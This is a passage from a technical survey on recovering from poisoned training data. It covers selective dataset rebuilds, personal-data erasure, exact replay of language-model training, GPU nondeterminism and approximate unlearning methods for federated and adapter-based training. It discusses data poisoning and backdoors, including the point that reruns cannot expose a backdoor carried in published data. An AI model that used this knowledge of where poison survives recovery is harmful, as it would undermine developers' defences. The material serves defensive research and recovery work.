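A preparation step can skip a document if its input, code and settings are unchanged, much as Retro skipped actions whose inputs had not changed. In the example, the team has kept the extracted text and signatures of every document, including dropped ones. Deduplication comes before quality scoring, as in *FineWeb2*, so the returning documents have no scores yet. For simplicity, the quality filter here rejects nothing.

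| Step | Documents in a full rebuild | Documents in a selective rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the text | 800,000 | 0 |
| Compute signatures | 800,000 | 0 |
| Group copies and choose one | 800,000 | 150,000 |
| Score quality | 790,000 | 140,000 |
| Split into tokens | 790,000 | 140,000 |
| Total | 3,980,000 | 430,000 |

If every step takes the same time per document, the selective rebuild saves 89% of the work. The team still has to shuffle the documents and write the final training files, but that takes little computation.

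The saving is smaller if the poisoned data also affected the tools. Many quality filters are small models trained on examples of good and bad text. If those examples included mirror pages, the team has to retrain the filter and score all 790,000 documents, which reduces the saving to 73%.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually builds its vocabulary from strings that are common in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, includes individual Reddit usernames. Building a new tokenizer and retokenizing all the text would reduce the saving to 57%. It would also make every existing checkpoint unusable, because the model's weights are tied to token numbers that would now stand for different strings. A team that restarts partway through training therefore has to keep the old tokenizer, even if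 its vocabulary contains traces of the removed data.

The share of training that comes from each source may also need to change. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Olmo 3. The method is to train small trial models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the shares, and use that formula to choose a mixture. By default, it takes 3(m + 1) trial models for m sources, so 63 sources require 192.

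The team can sometimes remove a source without a new search for the best shares. If three sources had shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, removing the first and keeping the ratio between the other two gives 33% and 67%. But removing the mirror also adds documents to the archive and the forum, so the best shares for those two may have changed. If the archive and the forum are among 63 remaining sources, the team can keep the other 61 in their old ratios and treat them as one source. It then has only three shares to find, which takes 12 trial models by the same formula.

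Chen and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on a collection of sources that changed five times. Reuse achieved 95% of the improvement from recalculating everything, with 74% fewer trial models. It works less well when changed and unchanged sources affect the same abilities. For example, new code data also changes the best share for web pages about software development. The old ratios are also suspect if the trial models trained on the poisoned data.

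DVC, a version-control tool for data, has a command that automates the skipping, described in *repro*. It stores hashes of each step's inputs and outputs and runs only the steps whose inputs have changed. Because it works on whole steps, it would deduplicate all 800,000 documents again, but it could skip text extraction for unchanged sources if each source has its own extraction step. One option needs care after a poisoning because it runs a chosen step and everything after it while ignoring changes to earlier steps. A team that had just cleaned the raw data could therefore still build the new dataset from poisoned intermediate files.

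DVC's documentation also warns that stored results are unreliable for steps whose output varies between runs. In a recovery, however, the stored result is often the right one to use because the original run used it. If a language model rewrote the news articles, running it again would produce different text. Jarmak recommends recording such outputs and repeating only the work that depends on the changed step. This is sound as long as the team still trusts the language model.

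### Web pages and services that have changed

Pages and outside services may have changed since the original run. Fowler's *Event Sourcing* describes asking the outside system for its value on the original date instead of storing every reply. Dated web crawls make this possible for the pages they captured, but few services can reproduce their past answers. When a service can't, the team must choose between the stored response and a new one.

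| Outside source | Risk of using the stored response | Risk of fetching it again |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | It may contain the poison, or text the owner has since withdrawn | The page may be gone or changed, or an attacker may now own the address |
| Scoring or translation service | It repeats any fault the service had then | A newer version may give different results |

The stored response is the better default for anything that passed the check. Fetching the page again makes sense when the response was bad or nobody kept it. If the team has a hash of the original page, it can check whether the text has changed. If it has, the new text counts as a new data change and needs its own approval.

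Mixing old and new service responses can distort the dataset. In the example, 650,000 documents keep their old quality scores and 140,000 need new ones. If the scoring service has become stricter since it produced the old scores, it will reject returning news articles that would have passed before. The team can test this by sending a sample of the old documents through the current service. If the scores differ, the team should rescore every document or find the old version of the service.

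Some steps, such as ordering labels from paid workers, also have effects outside the pipeline. Fowler recommends switching off outgoing messages during a replay, since the outside system can't distinguish replayed requests from real ones. If a request must be sent again, Jarmak advises reusing the original identifier. A service that supports this can return the earlier result instead of repeating the work.

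### Erasing personal data

An append-only history can conflict with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which can require a company to erase personal data. After a team deletes a document from the current version of a table, anyone could still restore an older version that contains it. In Delta Lake, the team also has to run a separate command, vacuum, to delete the files that hold the document. Iceberg's clean-up never removes files that a tagged version needs, so a permanent tag on a trusted version also preserves the personal data in it.

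Several compromises are available:

- **Keep personal data separate.** Leanpub suggests one stream of events for private data and another for the rest. The team can delete the whole private stream, then add an entry telling other systems to delete their copies.
- **Limit how long versions last.** Apache Iceberg gives an example that keeps weekly versions for a month, monthly versions for six months and yearly versions forever. The yearly versions would have to be free of personal data.
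- **Encrypt the data and delete the key.** This works even on storage that doesn't allow deletion. One 32-byte key for each of the 9.7 billion documents in the final Olmo 3 collection would take about 310 gigabytes. Leanpub describes the method as acceptable under many sets of rules, so a team should check the ones that apply to it. It also fails if unencrypted text survives elsewhere, such as in the tokenized training files.

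After any of these erasures, the team can no longer rebuild the older versions exactly. The log should record that a lawful erasure took place, so that a later investigator doesn't mistake the gap for tampering. The team also needs to keep its list of erasures outside the dataset, because restoring an old version of the dataset would otherwise restore an old list.

The cluster labels from deduplication are also useful when the team erases someone's post. It has to delete every copy in the cluster that contains the same personal data, or the next rebuild may bring one back. After removing a poisoned page, by contrast, the team should restore the clean copies that deduplication dropped.

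## Replaying the training exactly

Once a team has a clean checkpoint, a rebuilt dataset and a complete run log, it can start training again. The replay is exact if it ends with the same weights and optimizer state, bit for bit, as a declared run without the removed data. The team has to declare that run in advance because "the same training without this data" can describe several runs that end with different weights.

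### The replay step by step

Abdullah X's system works through the log and manifest of the original run and changes only what the removed examples contributed:

1. Load the weights and optimizer state from the latest checkpoint that precedes every removed example.
2. Check the log and manifest against their hashes, and stop if the code, libraries or hardware differ from those of the original run.
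3. Read the record for the next microbatch. Reset all the random-number generators to its seed, and set the learning rate to its value.
4. Rebuild the microbatch in its original order. If an identifier is on the removal list, insert a dummy, which is a fixed filler sequence whose loss counts for zero. Otherwise, read the example from the cleaned dataset.
5. Run the forward and backward passes and add the gradient to a running total.
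6. If the record marks the end of an update, let the optimizer apply the total, then clear it. If the update has no real examples left, skip the optimizer and just clear the total.
7. After the last record, compute hashes of the weights and the optimizer state.

Suppose an update used 16 examples in four microbatches of four, and two of those examples are on the removal list. The replay still runs four microbatches of four, but the optimizer receives the sum of 14 contributions instead of 16.

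Some updates are likely to have no data left if the removed examples were consecutive, as they might be if a supplier's file went into training in one piece. With 16 examples per update, removing 203 consecutive examples would leave 11 or 12 updates empty.

Step 4 checks the removal list before it looks anything up, so the cleaned dataset doesn't need to contain the removed text. The dummy keeps the microbatch at its original size, but the GPU spends as much time on the dummy as on a real example. If the team wants to restore a clean copy that deduplication had dropped, it can cut or pad that copy to the same length and use it in place of the dummy. The replay can still be exact if the declared run includes the same substitution.

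### Why the loss is a sum and not an average

Many training programs average the loss over a batch. Suppose four examples have gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 12 for some weight, and the team removes the last example.

| | All four examples | Without the last |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 24 | 12 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The three remaining examples still contribute 2, 4 and 6 to the sum, but in the average each one's weight rises from a quarter to a third. The removal therefore also gives the good examples a third more influence on that update. Language model training usually averages over tokens, so removing a long document would increase the weight of the remaining documents more than removing a short one would.

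Abdullah X's program sums the losses so that removing data doesn't change the influence of the remaining data. Dividing the sum by a constant, such as the original number of tokens, would also work. A team could replay an averaged loss exactly too, but the result would match a different declared run, in which the removal does change that influence.

### Proof that the replay matches

Abdullah X carries out the declared run separately, as a reference to compare the replay with. Both runs start from the same checkpoint, follow the same log and use the same dummies, but the replay reads from a dataset without the removed examples.

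Let S be the complete state after a given microbatch, which consists of the weights, the optimizer state and the gradient total so far. Steps 3 to 6 then amount to one function:

$$S_j = F(S_{j-1},\ b_j,\ s_j,\ \eta_j,\ a_j)$$

Here b is the microbatch, including any dummies, s is the seed, η is the learning rate, and a is the flag that marks the end of an update. The proof is by induction:

- Both runs load the same checkpoint, so they start from the same state.
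- Suppose the states are still the same after microbatch j − 1. The kept examples have the same text in both datasets, and both runs put the same dummy in each removed slot, so b is the same. The seed, learning rate and flag come from the same record. F therefore receives identical inputs in both runs and produces the same state after microbatch j.

The states match after the first microbatch, so they match after the second, and so on to the end of the run.

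Abdullah X calls this argument "intentionally elementary". The difficult part is its main assumption that F always gives the same output for the same inputs, down to the last bit, which is often false of ordinary training programs. The proof also doesn't show that the reference run is clean. If the team picks a checkpoint from after the first poisoned example, the two runs still match, but the poison has influenced both.

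### Three versions of "trained without this data"

A training program can leave out examples in at least three ways:

| Version | Treatment of the removed examples | What changes for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Masked slots | A zero-weight dummy takes each one's place | Nothing in the recorded plan |
| Smaller batches | The program drops them before the forward pass | The size of the microbatch |
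| Repacked batches | The program fills the gaps with later examples | Grouping, seeds, learning rates and the number of updates |

Repacking the remaining examples changes the run the most. If a team removes 1,013 of 20,256 examples and packs the rest into full updates of 16, the run has 1,203 updates instead of 1,266. The model then trains on most of the remaining examples at a different point in the learning-rate schedule and alongside different examples.

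Abdullah X compared all three on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with four sets of removed examples. The table shows the distance between each result and the masked-slot reference run, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences over all 162 million weights.

| Removed examples | Share of the run replayed | Masked slots | Smaller batches | Repacked batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
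| 20 from early in the run | 100% | 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203 from the middle | 80.3% | 0 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203 from late in the run | 40.8% | 0 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013 at random | 100% | 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

A distance of 3.2 corresponds to about 0.00025 per weight. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one update, and the learning rate peaked at 0.00001, so the typical gap equals about 25 full-sized updates in one direction.

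The figures for smaller batches are surprising because, with a summed loss, dropping an example is mathematically the same as giving it zero weight. Unless the model makes random draws that depend on batch size, the whole gap must come from rounding. Yet when the two runs separated early, this gap grew as large as the one from repacking. Removing 20 early examples had about the same effect as removing 1,013 at random, which suggests that the time since the runs separated mattered more than how much data was removed.

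*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a likely explanation, although its tests covered models in use rather than in training. In these tests, one input stayed the same while the rest of its batch varied. Changing the batch size sometimes altered the result for that input, because the GPU software can handle different batch sizes differently. Changing only the text of the other inputs never did. A dummy changes the text but keeps the batch size, so the calculations for the remaining examples can stay identical.

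None of the three versions is safer than the others, because all of them leave out the same data. Abdullah X considers repacking appropriate for approximating a model trained independently on the remaining data. Masked slots suit a team that needs to show, step by step, what it changed.

### Results on three language models

Abdullah X tested exact replay on three models, each on a single GPU. Llama 3.2 1B was trained on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, and the replay left out 400 of those pairs.

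| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | RTX A6000 | A100 | RTX A6000 |
| Examples removed | 1,013 of 20,256 | 1,013 of 20,256 | 400 of 4,000 |
| Numbers compared in the model | 162,322,944 | 2,775,208,960 | 1,498,482,688 |
| Numbers that differed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original run | 370 seconds | 3,183 seconds | 1,723 seconds |
| Replay with nothing removed | 320 seconds | 3,192 seconds | 1,720 seconds |
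| Replay without the removed examples | 311 seconds | 3,136 seconds | 1,715 seconds |

The optimizer states also matched, as did the replays for the other three sets of examples on Pythia 160M. When nothing was removed, each replay reproduced the original run exactly, which shows that the log contained everything the program needed.

With the removed examples spread across the run, the replays cut the time by only 1.5% for Pythia 2.8B and 0.4% for Llama. The reduction for Pythia 160M seems to be 16%, but its replay with nothing removed was nearly as fast, so removing examples explains little of the reduction.

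The reference run and the replay use mostly the same code, so a bug in that code could affect both and go unnoticed. All three experiments continued training from published models rather than replaying a full pretraining run, and each handled only one removal request.

The team may find a second batch of poisoned examples after the first replay. If it saved checkpoints during that replay, it can restart from the last one saved before the model trained on any of the second batch. The replay already left out the first batch, so the team doesn't have to go back to the original run.

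### Why the same inputs can give different weights

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order of an addition can affect its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- Adding from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- Adding the small numbers first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

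Real formats keep more digits, but each model update involves adding millions of numbers. A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combines the partial results. In some programs, the threads use atomic additions to add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order can differ between two runs on the same machine with the same seed.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, and Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, describe the main causes and their remedies:

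| Cause | When it can change the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Threads add in the order they finish | Any repeat of the run | Fix the order |
| GPUs split a sum at different points | A change in the number or arrangement of GPUs | Keep the same arrangement, or avoid rounding partial sums |
| The software picks a different routine | A new library version or a new speed test | Fix the version and the choice of routine |
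| The chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds | A different compiler or chip | Force one method everywhere |
| Some chips treat tiny numbers as zero | A different type of chip | Treat them as zero everywhere |
| Random-number generators differ | A different chip or division of work | Compute each number from the seed and its position |

Some software times several routines for the same calculation and picks the fastest. The choice can change after a library update, which is easy to overlook, or because the machine was busier during the test. Abdullah X's program therefore turns off automatic selection and turns on PyTorch's strict deterministic mode.

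Fixing the random seed does not solve these problems. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its training software, distinguishes seeded runs, which take little extra time, from runs that are deterministic to the last bit. vLLM's *Reproducibility* lists the changes needed for one set of tools that runs on several NVIDIA GPUs. The user removes one attention program, turns on deterministic mode in both the training and the generating software, fixes the pattern in which GPUs combine their results, and forbids non-deterministic routines. A team should save such settings in the session records, since a replay without them may not match.

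### Deterministic training across many GPUs

Large developers have begun to build exact repeatability into their training systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic routines for training and use, with minimal loss of speed. *DASH* (2026) calls bit-for-bit repeatable training an increasingly standard practice in industry. It reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a common attention program, reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. A better schedule for the additions made the slow part up to 1.28 times as fast.

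Most deterministic systems can repeat a run only on the same arrangement of GPUs. This seriously restricts a replay that starts weeks later, when half the original machines may be busy with another project.

Rhyner and colleagues' system, CertiSum, removes the restriction for MXFP4, a format that stores each number in about 4 bits. The products of these numbers are whole multiples of a small common unit, and the 32-bit running total can exactly hold any whole number of these units up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). If the products' absolute values add up to less than that, no partial sum needs rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. On a collection of educational web text, 99.2% of the results met this condition.

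CertiSum checks the condition quickly using summaries of the inputs and recomputes doubtful results with slower, exact arithmetic. It sends attention and most weight-gradient calculations straight to the exact routines. In total, the exact routines handle 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic.

In one test, Rhyner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 updates and changed the number or arrangement of GPUs every 40 updates. The loss at every update matched that of an uninterrupted run on one GPU. The saved weights and optimizer states matched those of a one-GPU run that stopped and resumed at the same points. An ordinary version of the program diverged at update 41, immediately after the first change, and its loss later differed by up to 4.2%. CertiSum also gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs.

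Donaghy and colleagues at the AI company Gensyn used a more general and much slower method. They trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 GPUs. Their software fixes the order of every addition, including those between machines, so anyone can repeat an update on one NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. Technical problems split the run into seven parts. After each restart, the team compared hashes for the updates the program had to repeat, which confirmed that it had resumed correctly.

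| System | What can change without affecting the result | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library, in deterministic mode | Nothing | 2% |
| CertiSum | The number, arrangement and make of the GPUs | 11.8–60.5% on larger inputs |
| OPEN-1B | The type of machine, including ordinary processors | About 5 times as slow |

The 2% figure comes from Rhyner and colleagues' survey of earlier systems. The baselines differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of the overhead of each guarantee.

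A cluster must also read the data in the same order. Ordinary data loaders often assign examples according to the number of GPUs, so changing that number changes the batches. OPEN-1B instead uses a single numbered series of text windows that depends only on the seed and the list of files. With R groups of GPUs, group r reads every window whose number leaves a remainder of r when divided by R. Changing R affects which GPU reads a window but not which update uses it. To resume, the program needs the number of documents used from each source, the current pass, the state of the generator that mixes the sources, and any text left over from the last window.

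This design makes it harder to remove a document. The program joins documents end to end and cuts the text into windows of equal length, so deleting one document shifts the text in every later window. To keep the other windows intact, a team would have to replace the document with the same number of dummy tokens. Giving the original text zero weight would not be enough, because OPEN-1B can use earlier documents in a window when it predicts later ones, so the poisoned text would still influence what it learns from the clean document that follows.

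Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 updates of OPEN-1B's training, so many people can verify different parts of the run at the same time. A selective replay cannot be divided this way, because it produces new weights from the first removed example onward and nobody has checkpoints for those. Each update has to wait for the one before it.

### How small differences grow

Kwok and colleagues found that tiny changes early in training lead to different models, while later changes have less effect. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked such differences number by number. They recorded errors from faulty GPUs, applied them to a small model that predicts the activity of 1,017 chemical compounds, and then continued training on healthy GPUs.

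In one case, a single weight differed from the clean run after the first update. After 63 more updates, 52,128 weights differed, or about 4% of the model, and so did all 1,017 predictions. Yet the 63 recorded losses were identical to the clean run's, and the model ranked the same 20 compounds at the top in the same order.

A matching loss curve therefore doesn't prove that a replay was exact. A team that needs proof has to compare hashes of the complete state. The example also shows that a model can differ in thousands of weights without any change in the result its users need.

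The size of the initial error was a poor predictor of its effect. In another test, Yi and colleagues averaged one faulty gradient with healthy ones from 1, 3 or 7 other GPUs. More healthy gradients made the error smaller, but only the case with 3 other GPUs changed the order of the top 20.

Reinforcement learning can be more sensitive to tiny numerical differences because the model trains on its own output. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* cites several studies in which reinforcement learning amplified such differences between the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model on them.

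### Why the weights alone are not enough

A restoration also needs the optimizer state, because Adam moves each weight by roughly

$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{\text{average gradient}}{\sqrt{\text{average squared gradient}}}$$

where both are running averages that the optimizer keeps. Suppose a weight's gradients are usually close to 1 or −1 and mostly cancel out, so the average gradient is 0.1 and the average square is 1. The next gradient is 1. With the usual decay rate of 0.9, the average rises to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, and the weight moves by 0.19 times the learning rate.

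If the team restored only the weights, Adam would have no gradient history. It corrects for this by treating the first gradient as the average, so the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate, about five times as far as it would with the history restored. Every weight with noisy gradients takes an oversized step in the same way, which helps explain why the loss can spike after an incomplete restoration.

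Restoring Adam's averages without its step counter, or the counter without the averages, causes a different error. Suppose the gradients are steady at 1 and the averages are reset to zero while the counter still shows thousands of steps. Adam then skips its correction for missing history. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the averages become 0.1 and 0.001 on the next step, and the weight moves about 3.2 times as far as it should.

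Yi and colleagues compared partial and complete restoration in two cases where a faulty gradient had changed which compounds were in the top 20. They let training continue for up to 32 updates, then restored part or all of the clean run's state. Some partial restorations replaced only the weights. Partial restoration brought back the right 20 compounds in 30 of 32 attempts, but never the full ranking or the exact state. Complete restoration recovered the later run in all 16 attempts.

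On one type of GPU, restoring only the weights worked immediately after the fault and after 8 and 32 updates, but failed after 1 update. A partial restoration that passes a test may therefore have passed by luck. The model was small and the runs lasted only 64 updates, so the 30 out of 32 figure can't be used to estimate how often partial restoration would work for a language model.

Yi and colleagues found the same pattern with an AI agent that used faulty predictions to decide which compounds needed a heart-safety test. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it corrected none of the 39 changed decisions, because the old values were still in the agent's history. Restoring the agent's entire earlier state and giving it the right predictions corrected all 39.

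### When a bit-for-bit match is worth having

A model can be safe without matching any particular run. The masked-slot and smaller-batch versions of Pythia 160M learned from the same examples, so they are equally clean even though their weights differ. Exact replay also doesn't remove poison the team has missed. The evidence that a model never saw a piece of data is in the log and the procedure because, as Abdullah X points out, the weights can't prove it.

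Exactness is most useful for checking the replay itself. Before removing anything, a team can replay a short stretch between two saved checkpoints and compare the hash of the result with that of the second checkpoint. If the hashes differ, something is missing from the log or has changed in the environment, and the team finds out within hours instead of at the end of a long run. The same check works at the start of the real replay. If the replay begins at update 750 and the first removed example is in update 780, the state just before update 780 should match the original run.

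Exact replay also makes hardware faults and software bugs easier to find. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) says that engineers usually compare the losses and gradient sizes of two runs, but these measurements are noisy and give little indication of where a fault began. If two runs should agree on every bit, the first difference shows where to look.

Outside auditors can also rerun part of OPEN-1B's training to confirm that it used the published data and code. Donaghy and colleagues argue that this would expose a backdoor from undisclosed data. Rerunning would miss a backdoor that came from the published data, because the auditors would train on the same poisoned documents and get matching hashes.

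Whether deterministic training is worthwhile depends on how much it slows the run. If the slowdown is a few percent, it is worth using from the start, because a team can't add it to a finished run. OPEN-1B's guarantee is much harder to justify for a team that only wants a clean model. Training took 27.8 days, but would have taken about four at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary PyTorch. They had also switched to 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown, and the final loss was about 0.2 higher than in an ordinary 16-bit run. In the same 27.8 days, a team could retrain from scratch by ordinary methods and have more than three weeks left to search for poison it had missed.

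If the original type of GPU is no longer available, the team can still restore the complete state and follow the log with the same data order and learning rates. The replay leaves out the same examples, but the team can't confirm this by comparing hashes and has to rely on the code, the log and tests of the finished model.

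## Cheaper replay that is only approximate

When the removed examples are scattered across a run, an exact replay takes nearly as long as the original training. Some methods do less work but produce a model that is only close to the clean one. Others arrange the training in advance so that the team can remove data later without much retraining.

### Carrying the correction forward

In the one-weight example, subtracting the bad update's original 9 removed too much, because only 4.5 of it was left at the end. Subtracting 4.5 from the final weight of 9.5 gives 5, which is exactly the clean result.

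To find out what is left in a real model, a team would have to follow the gap between the two runs through every later update. Let w be the weights of the clean run and w + δ those of the poisoned run. One step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η changes the gap to

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla L_t(w_t + \delta_t) - \nabla L_t(w_t)\big) \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

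Here H is the Hessian, the curvature of the loss on that step's batch, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the gap as it is. If update k was the bad one, the gap at the end of the run is roughly the product of all the later factors and the original gap:

$$\delta_T \approx (I - \eta H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{k+1})\;\delta_{k+1}$$

In the example, the learning rate is 0.5 and the curvature is 1 everywhere, so every factor is 0.5.

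The formula breaks down over a long training run of a large network. A network's curvature changes with its weights, so the approximation holds only while the gap is small. Errors can also grow. In the example, every factor is below 1, so any error in the estimate would fade. But a network's loss curves downward in some directions, where the factor is above 1. Over 1,000 updates, a factor of 1.01 multiplies the gap, and any error in the estimate, by about 21,000.

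Following the gap through every later update would also take longer than replaying those updates. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Software can compute the Hessian's effect on one particular gap without writing the matrix out, but this takes more work than computing a gradient on the same batch. With Adam, the team would have to follow the gaps in both running averages as well.

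Abdullah X uses a much cruder correction for urgent deletion requests. It estimates the curvature once, at the final weights, and takes a single step that raises the loss on the removed examples. It then trains the model briefly on the remaining data and tests it. If the model fails any test, the system falls back on exact replay.

### Estimating what honest participants would have sent

In federated learning, many phones or organizations, called clients, train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current weights, each client computes a gradient on its own data, and the server combines the gradients into one update. Google trains the word-prediction model in its Gboard keyboard this way. If some clients turn out to be malicious, retraining without them requires all the honest clients to repeat their work.

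The server has already received every client's gradients once, however, and it can keep them. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, start again from the original initial weights without the malicious clients, and estimate what each honest client would now send:

$$\hat{g} = \bar{g} + \tilde{H}\,(\hat{w} - \bar{w})$$

The client computed the recorded gradient ḡ at the weights w̄. The recovered run has reached the weights ŵ, and H̃ is an estimate of the curvature of that client's loss.

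The one-weight example shows what the second term does. The last good example had a target of 8. In the original run, the weight was 11 at that point, so the gradient was 11 − 8 = 3. In the clean run, the weight is 2. The estimate is 3 + 1 × (2 − 11) = −6, which equals the true gradient, 2 − 8. Subtracting half of it moves the weight from 2 to 5, the correct value. Reusing the recorded gradient of 3 unchanged would move the weight to 0.5, the same wrong answer as subtracting 9. When Cao and colleagues reused recorded gradients unchanged, the recovered models did little better than random guessing.

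The server infers the curvature from how much a client's gradient changed when the weights changed, using a standard algorithm called L-BFGS. This requires some true gradients for comparison, so the server asks the clients for exact ones:

- in the first 20 rounds,
- in every tenth round after that,
- in the last 5 rounds,
- and whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value, in which case it asks only the client concerned.

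In a run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule includes 222 exact rounds, or 11%. The measured savings are consistent with this. In one test, every client avoided 88.5% to 88.9% of the work of retraining.

The recovered models were about as good as retrained ones. In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced its success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits. On a set of shopping records, the exact rounds at the end lowered the error rate from 18% to 13%.

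Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the replayed model can end up from a retrained one, provided the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least some amount μ in every direction. With a small learning rate, the eventual distance is at most about 2M/μ, where M is the largest error in any estimated gradient. A neural network's loss has directions with no upward curvature, so the proof doesn't cover the networks in the experiments, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

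FedRecover needs a lot of storage. The experiments used up to 200 gigabytes for small networks, and Cao and colleagues estimate 100 terabytes for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds of training a small image classifier. In ordinary training of a model with 8 billion weights, saving the gradient and weights as 16-bit numbers would take 32 gigabytes per update, or 32 petabytes for a million updates. A batch's gradient also combines the effects of its good and bad examples, so the team could reuse the record only for batches that were entirely good.

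Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, reduce the storage with a method called Crab. The server keeps records only from the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, within those, from the 70% of clients whose gradients agreed best with the combined one, which is 42% of all client records. Crab also restarts from the latest stored model on which the malicious clients' influence was below a threshold set by the team, rather than from the beginning.

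Each honest client then trains briefly from the recovered weights. The server keeps the direction of the resulting change but scales it to the length of the change it recorded in the original run. In the one-weight example, the recorded change had a length of 1.5, so the weight would move from 2 to 3.5, which is the right direction but only half the correct distance.

In tests with 20 clients, half of them malicious, the poisoned model classified 46.7% of MNIST digits correctly. Crab raised this to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. A recovery round took 0.68 seconds with Crab, 1.47 with retraining and 2.67 with FedRecover. FedRecover's rounds were slower than retraining because the server's estimates take time, so FedRecover mostly moves work from the clients to the server. This helps if the clients are phones, but a company that trains in its own data centre would gain little because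 it pays for the clients' computing as well as the server's.

The stored weights that Crab starts from are a weakness after a deliberate attack, because its threshold allows some malicious influence to remain in them. Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the recovered model can differ from a retrained one, but the retrained model in their proof starts from the same stored weights, so any poison in those weights is in both models.

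### Confining the damage in advance

A team that expects to remove data can arrange training so that each example influences only part of the system. In SISA (Bourtoule et al.), each part is a separate model trained on its own shard of the data. With 20 equal shards, removing one example means retraining one model on 5% of the data.

The advantage shrinks as removals add up. If m bad examples lie at random among S shards, the average share of shards with at least one of them is

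$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^m$$

| Examples removed at random | Average share of 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Poison often comes from a single supplier or website, so a team can limit how many models it affects by keeping each source within one shard. Twenty bad documents from one source would then affect one model instead of about 13.

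SISA also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves a checkpoint after each slice. If the bad example is in the fourth slice, retraining starts from the checkpoint after the third. None of the resulting models has been trained on the removed data. But each model is trained on only a twentieth of the dataset, and every answer requires running all 20 of them, which is hard to justify for a large language model.

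Adapters make the idea affordable for fine-tuning. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a matrix of weights frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = \overline{W} + X^{\top}Y$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank-16 adapter, X and Y together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the matrix.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use this in a system called S³T, which trains the adapters of different layers on different slices:

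1. It trains the adapter in the model's last layer on slice 1, with the other adapters switched off.
2. It freezes that adapter and trains the one in the layer before it on slices 1 and 2.
3. It continues in the same way, adding one slice per stage.

If slice 3 turns out to be bad, the team switches off the third adapter and all later ones. The first two never depended on slice 3, so the system can keep running without retraining.

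This is point-in-time recovery again, so it also loses the good slices after the bad one. S³T reduces the loss by training several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. If slice 1 is bad, the first copy is useless, but the last copy loses only its final adapter and keeps the other three slices. If slice 2 is later found to be bad too, the third copy still has slices 3 and 4.

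Training in stages did little harm to quality. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights scored 51.6% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a test with 1,000 deletion requests on a small image dataset, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S³T to handle the deletions, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long. S³T requires more training beforehand, since using four orders of the data means four training runs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that nobody will ask to remove pretraining data.

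A simpler arrangement gives each supplier or customer a separate adapter. Deleting an adapter takes seconds and leaves the frozen weights exactly as they were. This removes all influence of the data it was trained on only if the adapter stayed completely separate. Abdullah X also requires that the base model's optimizer state stayed unchanged. Deletion also discards everything good the adapter learned. If only part of a supplier's data was bad, the team can train a new adapter on the rest without using anyone else's data.

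### Rewinding and training on the remaining data

Teams that made no such preparations can go back part of the way and continue without the bad data. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024, revised 2025) analyzes what this guarantees. The team loads the checkpoint from K steps before the end of the original training and trains for K steps on the retained data. That checkpoint may already reflect the bad data, which would rule it out for a selective replay. The team therefore finishes by adding random noise to all the weights to hide any remaining influence.

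The guarantee compares the recovered model with one that never saw the removed data and received the same kind of noise. For every set S of possible models,

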